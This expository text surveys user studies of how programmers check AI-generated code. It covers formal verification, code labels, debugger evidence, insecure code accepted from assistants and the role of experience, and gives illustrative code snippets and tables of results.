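AutoSD's reviewers had to decide for themselves whether a patch was correct. In *Do AI models help produce verified bug fixes?*, Huang, Mustafin and colleagues (2025) gave programmers a tool, AutoProof, that could check their repairs mathematically. The nine tasks involved repairing faulty classes in Eiffel, a programming language whose code includes contracts. A contract states what must be true before and after a routine runs, and what must always hold for an object. AutoProof tries to prove, without running the code, that it meets its contract for every permitted input.

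The researchers randomly assigned 29 volunteers to work with or without AI. Four people in the AI group did not turn up, which left 10 who could consult GPT-4o mini in a chat window and 15 without AI help. Everyone had up to two hours and could ask AutoProof to check a repair as often as they liked. The bugs ranged from an absolute-value function that returned negative numbers unchanged to a binary search that did not narrow its range properly.

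In Huang and colleagues' study, the group without AI solved more tasks and submitted fewer incorrect repairs. Nobody with AI solved the hardest task. The AI seemed to save some time on the easier tasks, but people could spend a long time following its suggestions without reaching a solution. The study included no significance tests because the groups were so small.

The overall result is also hard to interpret because it depends on experience. People with less than about five years of programming did much better with AI, while more experienced programmers did somewhat better without it. The researchers did not balance the groups for experience, so the group without AI may have scored higher partly because it had more experienced members. GPT-4o mini was a small model even in 2025, and Eiffel is a relatively rare language. Current models would presumably do better, so the scores are less informative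 today than the recordings of how people worked.

The recordings show a problem that Huang and colleagues call a hallucination loop. The AI suggests a plausible repair, AutoProof fails to verify it, and the programmer tries to fix the suggestion or asks for another, often without understanding why the proof failed. People sent an average of 3.6 prompts on tasks they failed to solve and 2.8 on those they solved. Half of the AI group never copied code from the chat, and only one copied repair became part of a final solution.

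A formal check therefore reduces the risk of accepting a wrong repair, but developers may still waste time on one. A developer who relies on an explanation may accept a wrong repair because the argument sounds right. With AutoProof, the same repair fails the check if it breaks the contract, but she may still spend half an hour on it because the explanation led her to the wrong part of the code. She can use the explanation as a guide to what to try next, and judge it by whether the next attempt gets closer to a proof.

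Huang and colleagues recommend giving the AI the prover's output along with the code, and reviewing each suggested change before trying it. They report a 91% success rate for people who worked this way, compared with 33% for those who pasted in the AI's code. The difference may be due more to the people than to the method, since a programmer who understands the prover's messages is more likely to find the bug anyway.

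The value of a proof also depends on the contract being right. In one task, a clock class allowed callers to set the hour to 24, although another part of its contract required the hour to be below 24. A prover can detect this conflict, but someone has to know which rule is right. A programmer who relaxed the wrong one might end up with a class that passes the check but can show 24 o'clock. If an AI also writes the contract, the developer has to judge that too. The programmers who judged generated assertions accepted about half of the wrong ones.

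### Telling programmers that an AI wrote the code

Simply telling people that an AI wrote the code can also change how carefully they check it. In *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2024), 28 people, mostly students, repaired Java code that GitHub Copilot had written. The researchers told half of them where the code came from. Nobody received an explanation of the code, although it contained the comments used to prompt Copilot. Of the 14 people who were not told, 11 said afterwards that they had not realized an AI had written it.

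| Measure | Told | Not told | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bugs repaired | 57.7% | 44.6% | 0.042 |
| Self-reported effort | 6.39 | 5.60 | 0.042 |
| Uses of search and navigation commands per task | 4.61 | 2.78 | 0.078 |
| Uses of Copilot per task | 11.2 | 6.1 | 0.093 |

The informed group repaired more bugs and reported more effort. They also seemed to search the code more, judging by their use of commands and the time their eyes spent moving between places on the screen, but neither difference was significant at the usual 5% level. Tang and colleagues did not report correcting for the many measures they tested, so even the two significant results in the table are uncertain.

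Some of the informed group's additional repairs may have come from Copilot rather than from greater care. All participants could use the tool for help, and the informed group used it nearly twice as often. The researchers also chose prompts that made Copilot produce errors, and every piece of code participants had to repair contained at least one. The study therefore can't show whether the label would also make people reject or rewrite code that works.

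The result is now mainly of historical interest, because developers who use an assistant usually know that it wrote the code. Some participants also wanted to know the reasons behind the code. One pointed out that a human author can answer questions about their thinking, while how Copilot produced the code was unknown. Many assistants can now give reasons, but the study does not show whether reasons would have made participants check the code more or less.

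### Results a developer can rerun

The assistant's explanation of `highest_average` was only an argument that the loop was right, and a developer has to think it through to find the gap. The AutoSD record lists the values `start` took, 0 and 1, and she can check them in a few seconds by running the function, then try other inputs. If the values are wrong, she will see it when she runs the function, but she may read a faulty argument several times without noticing the fault.

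An explanation that reports a debugging experiment helps a developer only if she reruns the experiment, because a model can invent results and present them in the same layout as real ones. Kang and colleagues tried a version of AutoSD in which the language model made up the debugger's output. The share of runs that produced a patch passing all tests fell from 73% to 63%. With real output, patches were 12.4 percentage points more likely to pass if the model had declared the debugging finished, but with invented output they were 11 points less likely.

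Developers today often have access to real results from the tools an assistant runs. The model in *ChatDBG Augmenting Debugging with Large Language Models* (2025) can control a debugger while answering a programmer's questions, and Claude Code's transcript viewer shows the details of the tools it has run. But the assistant's closing message may contain only a claim that the problem is solved, so the developer has to open the record of those tool runs to find evidence she can check.

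None of the three main studies tests whether people judge code better with an explanation that includes observed behaviour than with one that gives only reasoning. Reviewers in the AutoSD study saw either both hypotheses and debugger results or neither. Huang and colleagues compared people with and without a chatbot, all of whom had the prover. Tang and colleagues varied only the label.

In *Validating AI-Generated Code with Live Programming* (Ferdowsi, Huang and colleagues, 2023), 17 people chose among AI suggestions for two Python tasks. Eight of them saw the values of variables beside the code, updated as they edited it. The other nine had to run the code and print the values themselves. In each task, three of the nine accepted wrong code or ran out of time, while none of the eight did. With so few people, the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.206 for each task).

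In one of the failures, a false claim misled a participant who could have checked it. The task was to find the most common pair of letters in a string and to choose the alphabetically first pair if there was a tie. The participant picked a suggestion partly because of its comments, which included a false claim that the code resolved ties alphabetically. The participant ran the code on the given input, which contained a tie, but did not notice the problem.

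*Show Me Why It's Correct* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) had 28 developers choose among automatically generated patches. The iFix tool showed them the values of relevant variables in the faulty program and under each patch, side by side. Compared with inspecting patches by hand, iFix raised the success rate by 40%, cut the time by 36% and increased confidence by 50%. Compared with a tool that narrowed down patches by asking developers questions, iFix raised the success rate by only 8% but cut the time by 33%. The study shows that seeing these values helps, but it didn't test whether they help more than a written argument for a patch, which neither alternative provided.

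An example from Wang and colleagues also shows why values may not be enough. A statistical program computed a negative variance on large samples because a product overflowed its numeric type. A repair tool produced 33 patches that passed all the tests and made the variance positive, including one that ignored the size of one of the two samples. To choose the right patch, a developer had to infer the overflow from the values, and a written explanation could help with that.

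In a direct test, all participants would get the same patches and the same hypotheses about the bug. One group would also see the debugger's results, and another would read an argument of similar length without them. Some people in each group should be able to run the code, and the researchers should record who does. Otherwise, they might not be able to tell whether readers checked an explanation or trusted it more only because the debugger's results made it look scientific.

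*AutoCodeSherpa* (2025) turns an explanation of a bug into a test that software can run on a proposed patch to see whether the bug still occurs. For 396 patches from an AI agent, these tests rejected 105 of the 245 wrong ones and 19 of the 151 correct ones. In 15 of those 19 cases, the test itself was wrong. A developer would still have to review the remaining 272 patches, of which 140 were wrong.

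## Accepting insecure code from an assistant

Developers rarely have a failing test to help them find a security flaw, because an insecure program usually works as its users expect unless someone attacks it.

### An encryption function that passes its tests

The following invented Python code encrypts a message with AES, a widely used encryption standard, and decrypts it again:

```python
from Crypto.Cipher import AES

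def encrypt(message, key):
    cipher = AES.new(key, AES.MODE_EAX)
    ciphertext, tag = cipher.encrypt_and_digest(message)
    return cipher.nonce, ciphertext

def decrypt(nonce, ciphertext, key):
    cipher = AES.new(key, AES.MODE_EAX, nonce=nonce)
    return cipher.decrypt(ciphertext)
```

EAX mode is a good choice because it keeps the message secret and produces a tag, a short code that lets the receiver detect tampering. But `encrypt` doesn't return the tag, so `decrypt` can't check it. A test that encrypts a message, decrypts it and compares the result with the original will still pass for any message.

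Suppose the message is `Pay 100`. An attacker who can guess its layout can change it to `Pay 900` without the key. In this mode, flipping one bit of the encrypted text flips the same bit of the message, and the characters 1 and 9 differ by one bit. To fix the code, a developer would also return the tag and call `decrypt_and_verify`, which raises an error if anyone has changed the text.

A test could expose the flaw by altering the encrypted text and expecting an error, but a developer would only write that test if she already knew about the danger. An explanation might not help her either, because one such as "The function uses AES with a fresh random value for each message" is true but leaves out the authentication tag.

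### Two early experiments with Codex

*Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022) describes a participant who received code with this flaw from an AI assistant. Because the code didn't return the tag, the participant assumed the tag was unnecessary and submitted the answer.

The experiment had 47 participants, mostly students, who worked on five short tasks that each carried a security risk. The researchers randomly assigned 33 of them to work with OpenAI's Codex, an early code-writing model, and 14 to work without it. Everyone could search the web and run their code. The Codex group typed requests and copied what they wanted from the output.

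| Task | Secure with Codex | Secure without |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt text (Python) | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message (Python) | 3% | 21% |
| Open files in one directory only (Python) | 12% | 29% |
| Add a row to a database (JavaScript) | 36% | 50% |
| Write a number with commas (C) | 21% | 14% |

The Codex group did worse on four of the five tasks. They did slightly better on the C task, although none of their secure answers met all of its requirements.

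Perry and colleagues conclude that people with the assistant wrote significantly less secure code, but their statistical evidence is less clear. In a regression adjusting for security courses, student status and programming experience, the odds of a secure answer across all tasks were roughly half as high with Codex as without it (p = 0.056). The effect did not pass their corrected significance threshold on any single task.

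The paper also reports its database result inconsistently. The risk was SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into an input field, such as one for a name, and the program runs it. The paper's text reports that 36% of the Codex group and 7% of the control group wrote vulnerable code (p = 0.041). Its table gives 21% for the control group, which would make the p-value about 0.3.

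On every task, participants who used Codex rated their own answers as more secure, on average, than the control group rated theirs. Among people whose encryption was insecure, the average rating was 3.5 with Codex and 2.0 without, though only two people in the control group seem to have written insecure encryption. In the directory task, Codex users who wrote secure code rated their trust in Codex at 1.5, while those who wrote insecure code rated it at 4.0. People who knew more about security may have been both more likely to write secure code and less likely to trust the model.

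One participant did check the assistant's code for the signing task. It was missing an import, which the participant identified from the error messages and fixed. The participant then wrote tests and submitted the code once it passed them. The code was still insecure, and the tests could not have revealed this because they only checked whether the signing worked.

Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues reached a less worrying conclusion in *Lost at C* (2022). They asked 58 students to write 11 functions for a shopping list in C, where a small mistake in handling memory can let an attacker overwrite data. Half the students received suggestions from a smaller Codex model as they typed. Everyone had two weeks and a basic set of tests.

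One student accepted a suggested function that writes an item's name, price and quantity into a block of memory. The function passed the basic tests, but it used `sprintf`, which doesn't limit how much it writes, so a long name can run past the end of the block. The safe version, `snprintf`, stops at a set limit.

Sandoval and colleagues found that students using an AI assistant wrote severe security bugs at a rate no more than 10% above that of the control group. The assisted students had typed 63% of their bugs themselves, and 36% came from suggestions, some of which the students had edited. They had also typed 60% of the code, so bugs were about as common in the code they typed as in the code that came from suggestions.

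Some of the bugs are also hard to attribute to either the student or the assistant. One common memory error first appeared in a suggestion for 17 of the 24 assisted students who made it. One student saw the error in 69 suggestions and accepted five of them.

### Why the two experiments disagree

The tasks probably explain much of the difference. In most of Perry and colleagues' tasks, a secure answer depended on knowing one or two facts. For example, checking that a file's path starts with `/safedir` looks sufficient, but `/safedir/../private` starts the same way and leads outside the directory. Some participants who got this right had found the answer on the web, and Perry and colleagues suggest that people with an assistant may have searched less. The students writing C made many memory errors with or without help, so the assistant's errors may mostly have replaced similar errors of their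 own. Perry and colleagues also found no clear harm from the assistant on their own C task.

The statistical analyses also differed. Perry and colleagues looked for any difference between the groups, while Sandoval and colleagues used a non-inferiority test, which medical researchers use to show that a treatment's side effects are not unacceptably worse. They set 10% as the largest acceptable increase. The result was significant for functions that compiled (p = 0.04) but not quite for those that also passed the tests (p = 0.06), which a developer would be likely to use.

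The comparison also depends on how bugs are counted. Sandoval and colleagues counted bugs per line of code, and by this measure the assisted students had fewer severe bugs. But they also wrote more lines, and per compiling function they had about 6% more severe bugs than the control group (2.21 versus 2.09). The second measure would matter more to someone deciding whether to use a function, since extra lines don't make it any safer.

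The two experiments had control groups of 14 and 29 people, too few to rule out a moderate effect in either direction. Both used models that are long out of date.

### Forty-four professionals and no fully secure program

In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026) recruited 44 professional freelance developers with at least a year of Java experience and told them their code would be evaluated for security as well as correctness. Each developer did two tasks, one with GitHub Copilot running GPT-4o and one without AI. Everyone could use the web.

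One task was to open an encrypted connection to a server. The other was to let a desktop program count a user's unread Gmail messages through OAuth, which lets a program access an account without having the password. Both tasks relied on security interfaces, ready-made functions for jobs such as encryption and login.

| Result | With Copilot | Without Copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Working connection code | 22 of 22 | 22 of 22 |
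| Mean time | 14 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Working Gmail code | 20 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
| Mean time | 23 minutes | 62 minutes |
| Fully secure programs, both tasks | 0 | 0 |

Copilot made a large difference to whether the Gmail program worked (p = 0.007) but almost none to security. For instance, 18 of the 22 connection programs written with Copilot could use an outdated version of the encryption protocol, compared with 19 of the 22 written without it.

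None of the 44 connection programs checked that the server's certificate, its digital proof of identity, carried the intended server's name. An attacker with a valid certificate for another site could therefore impersonate that server. The programs still connected normally during the experiment because the server was genuine.

A program missing even one safeguard did not count as fully secure. Everyone failed this standard, so it cannot show whether Copilot helped or did harm. The counts of individual mistakes are more informative, and they suggest that Copilot's code was about as insecure as the developers' own. But twice as many people ended up with a working Gmail program when they used Copilot, and all of those programs were insecure. Nobody can attack a program that doesn't run, so an assistant can increase the amount of insecure software in use without making any one program less secure.

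After each task, the developers said whether they agreed they had solved it securely. The counts below were calculated from the percentages in the paper.

| Task and condition | Agreed | Neutral | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connection, with Copilot | 14 | 7 | 1 |
| Connection, without | 17 | 2 | 3 |
| Gmail, with Copilot | 17 | 3 | 2 |
| Gmail, without | 14 | 3 | 5 |

Over the two tasks, 31 of 44 answers expressed agreement in each condition. Fewer people recognized that their code was insecure when they had used Copilot (three, compared with eight without it), but Mousavi and colleagues found no statistically significant effect. Some of the five people who disagreed after the Gmail task may have done so because their program didn't work. The results therefore do not clearly replicate Perry and colleagues' finding that an assistant makes people surer of their code. People were still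 confident in insecure code, much as the programmers who judged generated assertions were equally confident whether their judgments were right or wrong.

The developers rarely asked Copilot about security. Seven mentioned it in their prompts, and five of those had copied the wording from the task description. One of the other two told Copilot to act as a security expert. The code in Copilot's first answer accepted any certificate, with a note that the developer should replace this part before real use. When the developer asked Copilot to check the code again, it fixed the problem. The other developer asked for a security review of the Gmail code, received several sound recommendations and finished the task without acting on them.

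Mousavi and colleagues later added a request for a security review to 38 of the saved conversations. Copilot then corrected the outdated protocol in 13 of 14 cases and the missing name check in 42%. Its reviews of the Gmail task included advice to protect stored passwords and tokens but omitted three other safeguards that all the programs lacked. Asking for a review takes little effort and is worth doing, but a developer who treats the reply as a complete list would still miss much of what was wrong.

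### From writing to reviewing

Developers who write code themselves have to decide how to handle each input as they go. Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *From Preventive to Reactive*, argue that AI assistants move this thinking to the review stage, when developers are also under time pressure. They interviewed 15 software engineers with one to five years of experience, then watched 14 of them do a programming task with Gemini 2.5 Pro, a reasoning model. The paper doesn't report whether the engineers saw or read the model's reasoning trace.

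The engineers could choose to add a feature, set up a new project or fix a bug. None of the task descriptions mentioned security. The engineers had just spent about half an hour discussing security, but according to most of the paper, none of them mentioned it in their first prompt. One passage gives the number who left it out as 12 of the 14.

Only two engineers found a security problem that the task hadn't pointed out. One was adding a page where users could update their profiles. The model's code took the user's account number from the request, so anyone could change another person's profile by sending a different number. The task description listed the account number as part of the request, so the code did what the engineer had asked, and a test in which users edited their own profiles would have passed. The engineer noticed that nothing checked who was sending the request.

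The model raised the risk of attackers overloading the service only because the other engineer asked whether any security concerns remained. The engineer admitted not having thought of this risk.

The claim that engineers shift their thinking about security to the review stage is based largely on what they said about their own habits. Bappy and colleagues did not observe anyone working without AI, so they cannot show that these engineers would have thought about security earlier if they had written the code themselves. One participant also said he was satisfied with the result for a research session but wouldn't be at work.

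Bappy and colleagues report that experience did not reliably predict who caught problems. One of the two successful engineers started working before AI tools became common, and the other started as they spread. With only two successes and nobody with more than five years of experience, the study could hardly have found a pattern. The grouping is also doubtful, because three of the six engineers classed as starting before 2022 had only two or three years of experience when the study took place in late 2025 and early 2026.

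### What these four studies leave open

The four studies measure whether people accept insecure code and whether they realize it. None varied the explanation that came with the code, so they cannot show whether reasoning text makes either more likely. In all four, the models produced the mistakes themselves, as they would at work.

Bappy and colleagues describe an experiment in which Serafini, Yardim and Naiakshina (2025) gave developers manipulated ChatGPT answers that contained insecure code. Security prompts and warning messages reduced how often developers used this code. Unlike a warning, a trace or explanation that describes the code may not alert the reader to a possible problem.

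### Showing programmers the alternatives

Anaya González, Rothkopf and colleagues (2025), in *HILDE*, changed what programmers see when a model completes their code. A language model writes one token at a time and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Normally the programmer sees only the result. HiLDe also shows some of the options that the model passed over:

1. It highlights the places in the code where another option would make an important difference.
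2. The programmer can open a list of alternatives at each of these places.
3. A short comment describes how each alternative differs, and a longer explanation appears when the programmer moves the pointer over it.
4. If the programmer picks an alternative, the model rewrites the code that follows.

In one example, the generated code runs users' passwords through the hash function SHA-256 and stores the results, which are hard to reverse. But SHA-256 is very fast, so someone who steals the stored hashes can test huge numbers of guesses. HiLDe offers `scrypt` as an alternative and explains that it needs a lot of memory, which makes large numbers of guesses harder to test. Code using either function would pass a test that registers a user and logs in.

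Eighteen programmers, mostly graduate students, each did two tasks with HiLDe and two with an ordinary assistant that used the same model. The ordinary assistant could offer up to five complete versions of the code, but it had no highlights or explanations. The researchers chose tasks that were likely to make the model write insecure code. They asked participants only to submit code they would be comfortable publishing, and did not tell them to focus on security.

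| Measure | HiLDe | Ordinary assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Mean vulnerabilities per person | 2.67 | 3.89 |
| Deliberate security repairs, share of all 42 | 71% | 29% |
| Mean time before accepting a suggestion | 76 seconds | 36 seconds |
| Mean time per task | 515 seconds | 396 seconds |
| Confidence in the solution (out of 5) | 4.4 | 4.5 |

Participants left 31% fewer vulnerabilities in their code with HiLDe (p = 0.01). They took about two minutes longer per task, but this difference narrowly missed significance (p = 0.053). Their confidence hardly changed and stayed high even though their code contained between two and three vulnerabilities per person. The paper says that trust in AI-generated code rose with HiLDe, but it reports averages of 3.39 with HiLDe and 3.72 without, so either the sentence or the numbers must be wrong.

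The result cannot be credited to the explanations alone, because HiLDe added highlights, alternatives and explanations at the same time. Sometimes the alternatives alone could explain the difference. For password hashing, the ordinary assistant only suggested SHA-256, while HiLDe also listed safer functions. The researchers had also tuned HiLDe's instructions slightly towards security, so its highlights and comments reminded people about security, which the ordinary assistant never did.

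Some signs suggest that the explanations mattered. Anaya González and colleagues cite an earlier study in which highlighting uncertain code did not by itself help programmers. In their own study, one participant picked a safer function from the ordinary assistant's suggestions without knowing what made it safer, and others accepted insecure versions when safer ones were available. Unlike the usual explanations, HiLDe's compare the code with an alternative the model could have written, so they can reveal a weakness that a description of the chosen code would leave out. To measure the explanations' effect, researchers would have to give two groups the same highlights and alternatives and show only one group the explanations.

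Choosing from HiLDe's list can also leave code insecure. In another task that required keeping files within `/safedir`, many participants replaced the simple check with `os.path.abspath`, which handles paths containing `..`. None of those using HiLDe chose `os.path.realpath`, which also handles symbolic links, files that redirect to another location. The only participant who fixed both problems was using the ordinary assistant and had consulted outside documentation.

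## How experience changes what programmers check

Experienced developers ought to catch more of an assistant's mistakes, but researchers use "experience" to mean at least three things: years of work, skill, and familiarity with the codebase being changed. Years of work are the easiest to record, and skill is harder because someone has to test it. A developer with twenty years of work behind her may know little about the payment system she started on last week, while an intern who has spent a summer on it may know that it always rounds amounts down.

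Most of the evidence comes from separate studies of different groups, ranging from marketing staff who don't program to researchers who have programmed for years. The groups did different tasks, so their scores can't be compared.

### Business users who expected mistakes

Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, recruited ten marketing and sales professionals who had never worked in programming or data science. Each judged eight analyses of a fictional TV company's marketing data, and every analysis had at least one flaw. A Llama model had written and run the code, which participants never saw. They read a plain-language explanation of the method and results, which the researchers had edited where necessary to match the code.

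Every task carried a highlighted warning that the AI often makes mistakes, and participants had to restate the AI's method in their own words. The three best performers earned a $6 bonus on top of the $8 fee. Even so, participants did not find any flaw consistently, and all ten missed some of the serious ones.

Participants needed no technical knowledge to spot many of these flaws. In one task, the AI was supposed to find the best price between $800 and $1,200 but tried only $1,000. Five of the ten participants noticed. In another, the AI explained sudden peaks in sales without considering holidays, and most participants missed this even though they worked in marketing. Participants objected more often to what an explanation said than to what it left out.

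Virk and Liu then divided the explanations into numbered steps and showed them to 18 other people. On half of the tasks, each step also came with two alternative methods. Eight of the nine people who saw only the steps noticed the single price, compared with four of the nine who also saw alternatives. With groups this small, the difference could easily be due to chance (p ≈ 0.13). Some participants recognized when an alternative was better than the AI's choice, and others did not. Virk and Liu found no link between this and professional experience, but that experience was in business, and they did not formally measure anyone's ability.

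### Beginners who predicted the intended result

In *I Would Have Written My Code Differently* (Zi, Li and colleagues, 2025), 32 students who had completed one programming course read Python functions written by Code Llama, an early code-writing model. Each student did five tasks, and half the functions were wrong. They first read a description of the problem and predicted the right output for three inputs. They then read the code and predicted what it would actually return for the same inputs. The researchers told them the code might contain bugs.

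The table counts a student as succeeding at a step only if all three predictions were right. The counts follow from the paper's totals.

| | Predicted the code's output | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| Understood the description (95 tasks) | 40 | 55 |
| Did not understand it (65 tasks) | 12 | 53 |

Students succeeded with the code in 52 of 160 tasks (32.5%). Understanding the problem helped, but even then they failed more often than not. They did significantly worse when the code was wrong.

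One task was to reverse every word in a list and then sort the list. A faulty version worked like this (slightly rewritten):

```python
def reverse_words(words):
    # reverse the words
    words = [w[::-1] for w in words]
    # sort the words
    words.sort()
    # reverse the words again
    return [w[::-1] for w in words]
```

Given the words "bus" and "car", this function should return "rac", "sub". It returns "car", "bus" because its last line reverses the letters in each word again. The comment above that line describes this step, but a reader has to compare it with the task to see that the step is a mistake. Across the whole study, comments had no detectable effect on students' success.

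Twenty-nine of the 32 students gave the same answer for the code as for the description at least once, although the code did something else. Zi and colleagues attribute this to automation bias, the tendency to assume that a machine is right. Repeating the answer may also have been a sensible guess. More than half of the students said the code contained Python features they didn't know, such as `[::-1]`, and someone who can't follow a line may assume it does what the description says. The 29 also include any student who repeated an answer in this way only once in 15 predictions.

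Predicting output is a stricter test than noticing a bug. Half of the students reported that they could see some code was wrong but couldn't work out what it would return. They might have rejected that code in practice, so the 32.5% success rate doesn't mean they would have accepted the rest.

### Clearer error messages for two levels of skill

To compare levels of skill directly, researchers have to give everyone the same task. In *Beyond the Traceback*, Moraru, Biswas and Gadiraju (2026) asked 103 people on Prolific to repair one of four short Python programs. Participants first answered eight multiple-choice questions about reading code, understanding error messages and finding faults. They then had three attempts to fix the program, and the researchers used hidden tests to check whether the repair worked.

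The researchers showed one group Python's own error message and the others a short or longer rewrite by a small Llama model. The short rewrite named the error and hinted at a repair in about 25 words. The longer one also discussed what the programmer had probably intended. One program called a function `maximum`, which doesn't exist in Python. The standard message for such an error is that the name is not defined, while a short rewrite might add that Python's function for finding the largest value has a different name.

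Readers rated the short rewrites as simpler in wording and less demanding than the standard messages. The effect on repairs was much less clear:

| Message | Lower-skill group repaired | Higher-skill group repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 6 of 13 (46%) | 15 of 22 (68%) |
| Short rewrite | 7 of 13 (54%) | 18 of 22 (82%) |
| Longer rewrite | 5 of 12 (42%) | 19 of 21 (90%) |

Moraru and colleagues found no statistically significant improvement from either rewrite. The groups were small, so a real benefit for skilled programmers remains possible. The rise from 68% to 90% would matter in practice, but chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 13% of the time.

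The longer message did best in the higher-skill group and worst in the lower-skill group. This pattern also conflicts with the expertise reversal effect, which *The Effects of Structured LLM-Generated Feedback on Programming Assignment Performance* (2026) describes as detailed guidance becoming less useful as learners gain expertise.

Much of the apparent gain came from one program, whose standard error message pointed to the wrong line. In the higher-skill group, two of six people repaired it with the standard message, and nine of eleven did so with a rewritten message that identified the right line. For the other three programs, the group's success rates were 13 of 16 with the standard message, 13 of 16 with the short rewrite and 15 of 16 with the longer one. The rewrites may therefore have helped mainly by giving the correct line, and clearer wording may have added little. In the lower-skill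 group, one of three people repaired the program without the right line and two of six with it, but nine people are too few to show whether less skilled programmers can use that information.

Skill made a larger difference than the message did. Overall, 80% of the higher-skill group repaired their program, compared with 47% of the lower-skill group. The groups also reflect experience, because the researchers put people with middling test scores (four or five right answers) in the higher group if they had at least five years of Python and in the lower group if they had less. The test score alone correlated moderately with successful repair (0.37).

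Years of experience did not predict test scores well. In a pilot with 60 other people, the number of questions answered correctly had almost no correlation with years of programming overall (0.06) and a weak correlation with years of Python (0.28). The pilot was too small to establish that either kind of experience predicts scores better than the other, but it gives good reason to doubt studies that classify developers as novices or experts by asking how long they have worked.

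### Juniors who review and colleagues who depend

*Verification-Conditioned Use* (Bastos and Ribeiro, 2026) reports interviews with thirteen interns and junior developers in Brazil about their habits. None had more than about two years in the role. The researchers showed them no code or explanations, so the interviews cover only what the participants remembered and chose to share.

Most participants said they use AI only where they can check the result. "I don't trust anything I can't validate," one said. Several said they review everything before accepting it. Bastos and Ribeiro conclude that newcomers are especially cautious because mistakes have worse consequences for them.

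The interviews themselves give reasons for doubt. Participants use AI for work with outside libraries that they consider not worth studying, and some said it lets them finish tasks in languages they haven't mastered. They would probably struggle to check such code thoroughly. One developer said he lets simple code pass and tests it later. Another let AI write a business rule for a financial project without understanding the rule. The client noticed an error, and the team had to reverse operations.

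Nearly all participants agreed that AI makes people dependent, but nearly all denied that it had happened to them. One described colleagues as "hostage to a prompt" but said that he used AI to learn. Only two were exceptions. One admitted a fear of being lost in complex situations, and the other admitted being dependent. The more likely explanation seems to be that people judge their colleagues more harshly than themselves, but the participants could all be right, since many came through the first author's personal network and may be unusually careful.

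Developers' accounts of their own reviewing, even when honest, are weak evidence of how carefully they checked the code, because they can't count the errors they missed. Someone who reads every line but overlooks half the bugs would truthfully report reviewing everything. The programmers who judged generated assertions, for instance, were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

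People may also fail to notice their own assumptions. In the study by Zi and colleagues, 29 of the 32 beginners gave at least one answer that fits the assumption that the code worked as described, but only three said they had made mistakes by assuming this. Interviews add another difficulty because developers are supposed to review code, and few want to tell a researcher that they don't. Bastos and Ribeiro acknowledge that participants' accounts may be more rationalized than their actual practice.

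Their claim that careful habits don't depend on career length is even weaker. They compare a developer with one year in the job to an intern with four months, and the intern doesn't use AI at work.

### Researchers who mostly run the code

Many people who program for a living are not software engineers. O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty (2026), in *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants*, analysed 506 written accounts from people who program for their research, nearly all of them at American universities. Half had at least six years of programming experience. In summer 2025, each described one recent task and how they decided whether the AI's output was acceptable. Most used ChatGPT.

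| Reported check | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Ran the code | 52.8% |
| Inspected the output | 22.5% |
| Read the code | 19.4% |
| Looked at a plot | 16.2% |
| Consulted documentation or another reference | 8.9% |
| Compared the result with a known one | 7.5% |
| Used automated tests | 2.8% |
| Asked the AI to explain | 2.8% |
| Had another person review it | 2.0% |

An account could mention several checks. O'Brien and colleagues counted only the checks people wrote down, so the real shares are probably higher. For example, someone who mentions inspecting a plot must have run the code, even if they didn't say so.

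The value of these checks depends on the task. If a researcher asks for thicker lines in a graph, looking at the graph is enough. But code that merges two tables can run without an error and still drop a tenth of the patients. One respondent checked for such mistakes by making two small data files whose correct result was easy to work out, then running the code on them. Of the 88 accounts of debugging, 31 mentioned only running the code, which shows that the error message is gone but not that the fix is correct.

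Only 14 people reported asking the AI to explain its code as a way to check it, and some of them also read the code themselves. Others may have read explanations that came with the answer without counting this as a check.

Researchers with more years of programming experience did not report different checks or more of them (the correlation between experience and number of checks was −0.03). They were more confident that they could do the task alone (correlation 0.28) and, to a lesser extent, that they could evaluate the AI's output (0.17), but they were no more or less confident in the AI. People with less than about four years of experience tended to trust the AI more than themselves, while those with more experience tended to trust themselves more.

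This confidence may be justified. An experienced physicist who reports running the code may also have noticed whether the energy came out negative, while a beginner who reports the same may have seen only that nothing crashed. O'Brien and colleagues could not see such differences or tell whether the code was correct. But people's confidence in evaluating the output had no detectable link with the checks they reported. It rose with their confidence in the AI (0.33) and in themselves (0.30), so a researcher who feels sure that generated code is right may simply trust the tool.

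### Which kind of experience finds errors

There is only weak evidence that programmers judge generated code better after more years of work. Years of experience barely predicted test scores in the pilot by Moraru and colleagues. They also made no detectable difference to how well programmers judged generated assertions or, in a very small study, to who noticed security problems. Most of the samples were small or covered a narrow range of careers, so these results don't rule out a benefit. But they suggest that a company can't rely on seniority alone when deciding who should approve code from an AI assistant.

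Tested skill has the best support, but the evidence comes from debugging, where people already knew from an error message that something was wrong. None of these studies tested people's skill beforehand and then measured how often they accepted faulty code that ran without an error.

Familiarity with the codebase should matter most for mistakes that depend on what a program is for. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026), which surveys earlier research, lists low code ownership (having written or maintained little of the code) among the factors that can make reviewers miss defects. It argues that subtle logical errors are hard to recognize without a deep understanding of the codebase. It also cites a study of Mozilla in which 54% of code reviews failed to identify bugs in changes that were then approved. That figure shows how often review fails even in an established project, but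 it doesn't measure how much better reviewers do on code they know.

In the case of the rolled-back financial rule, the client could see that the result was wrong because the client knew the rule. The developer who had accepted the code didn't know it, and he would not have learned it from more years of programming. Still, no experiment described so far has given the same generated code to developers who knew the project and to others who didn't. The 2025 trial with developers on familiar projects was designed to measure their speed, not the errors they missed.

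### Whether experts discount a persuasive explanation

None of these studies shows that experts discount a persuasive explanation when it is wrong. The closest evidence comes from ratings in *Exploring the Potential and Limitations of Large Language Models* (2025), where programmers with one year of experience rated AI explanations of faults higher on all five scales than programmers with three years did. The more experienced group's ratings also differed more between models, especially for conciseness and relevance.

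The paper infers that experienced developers treat such explanations as a supplement, not an authority. That may be true, but three years is not much experience, and a developer can give an explanation a lower rating without having found an error in it. The professionals who were less satisfied than students with explanations of patches may not have found errors either.

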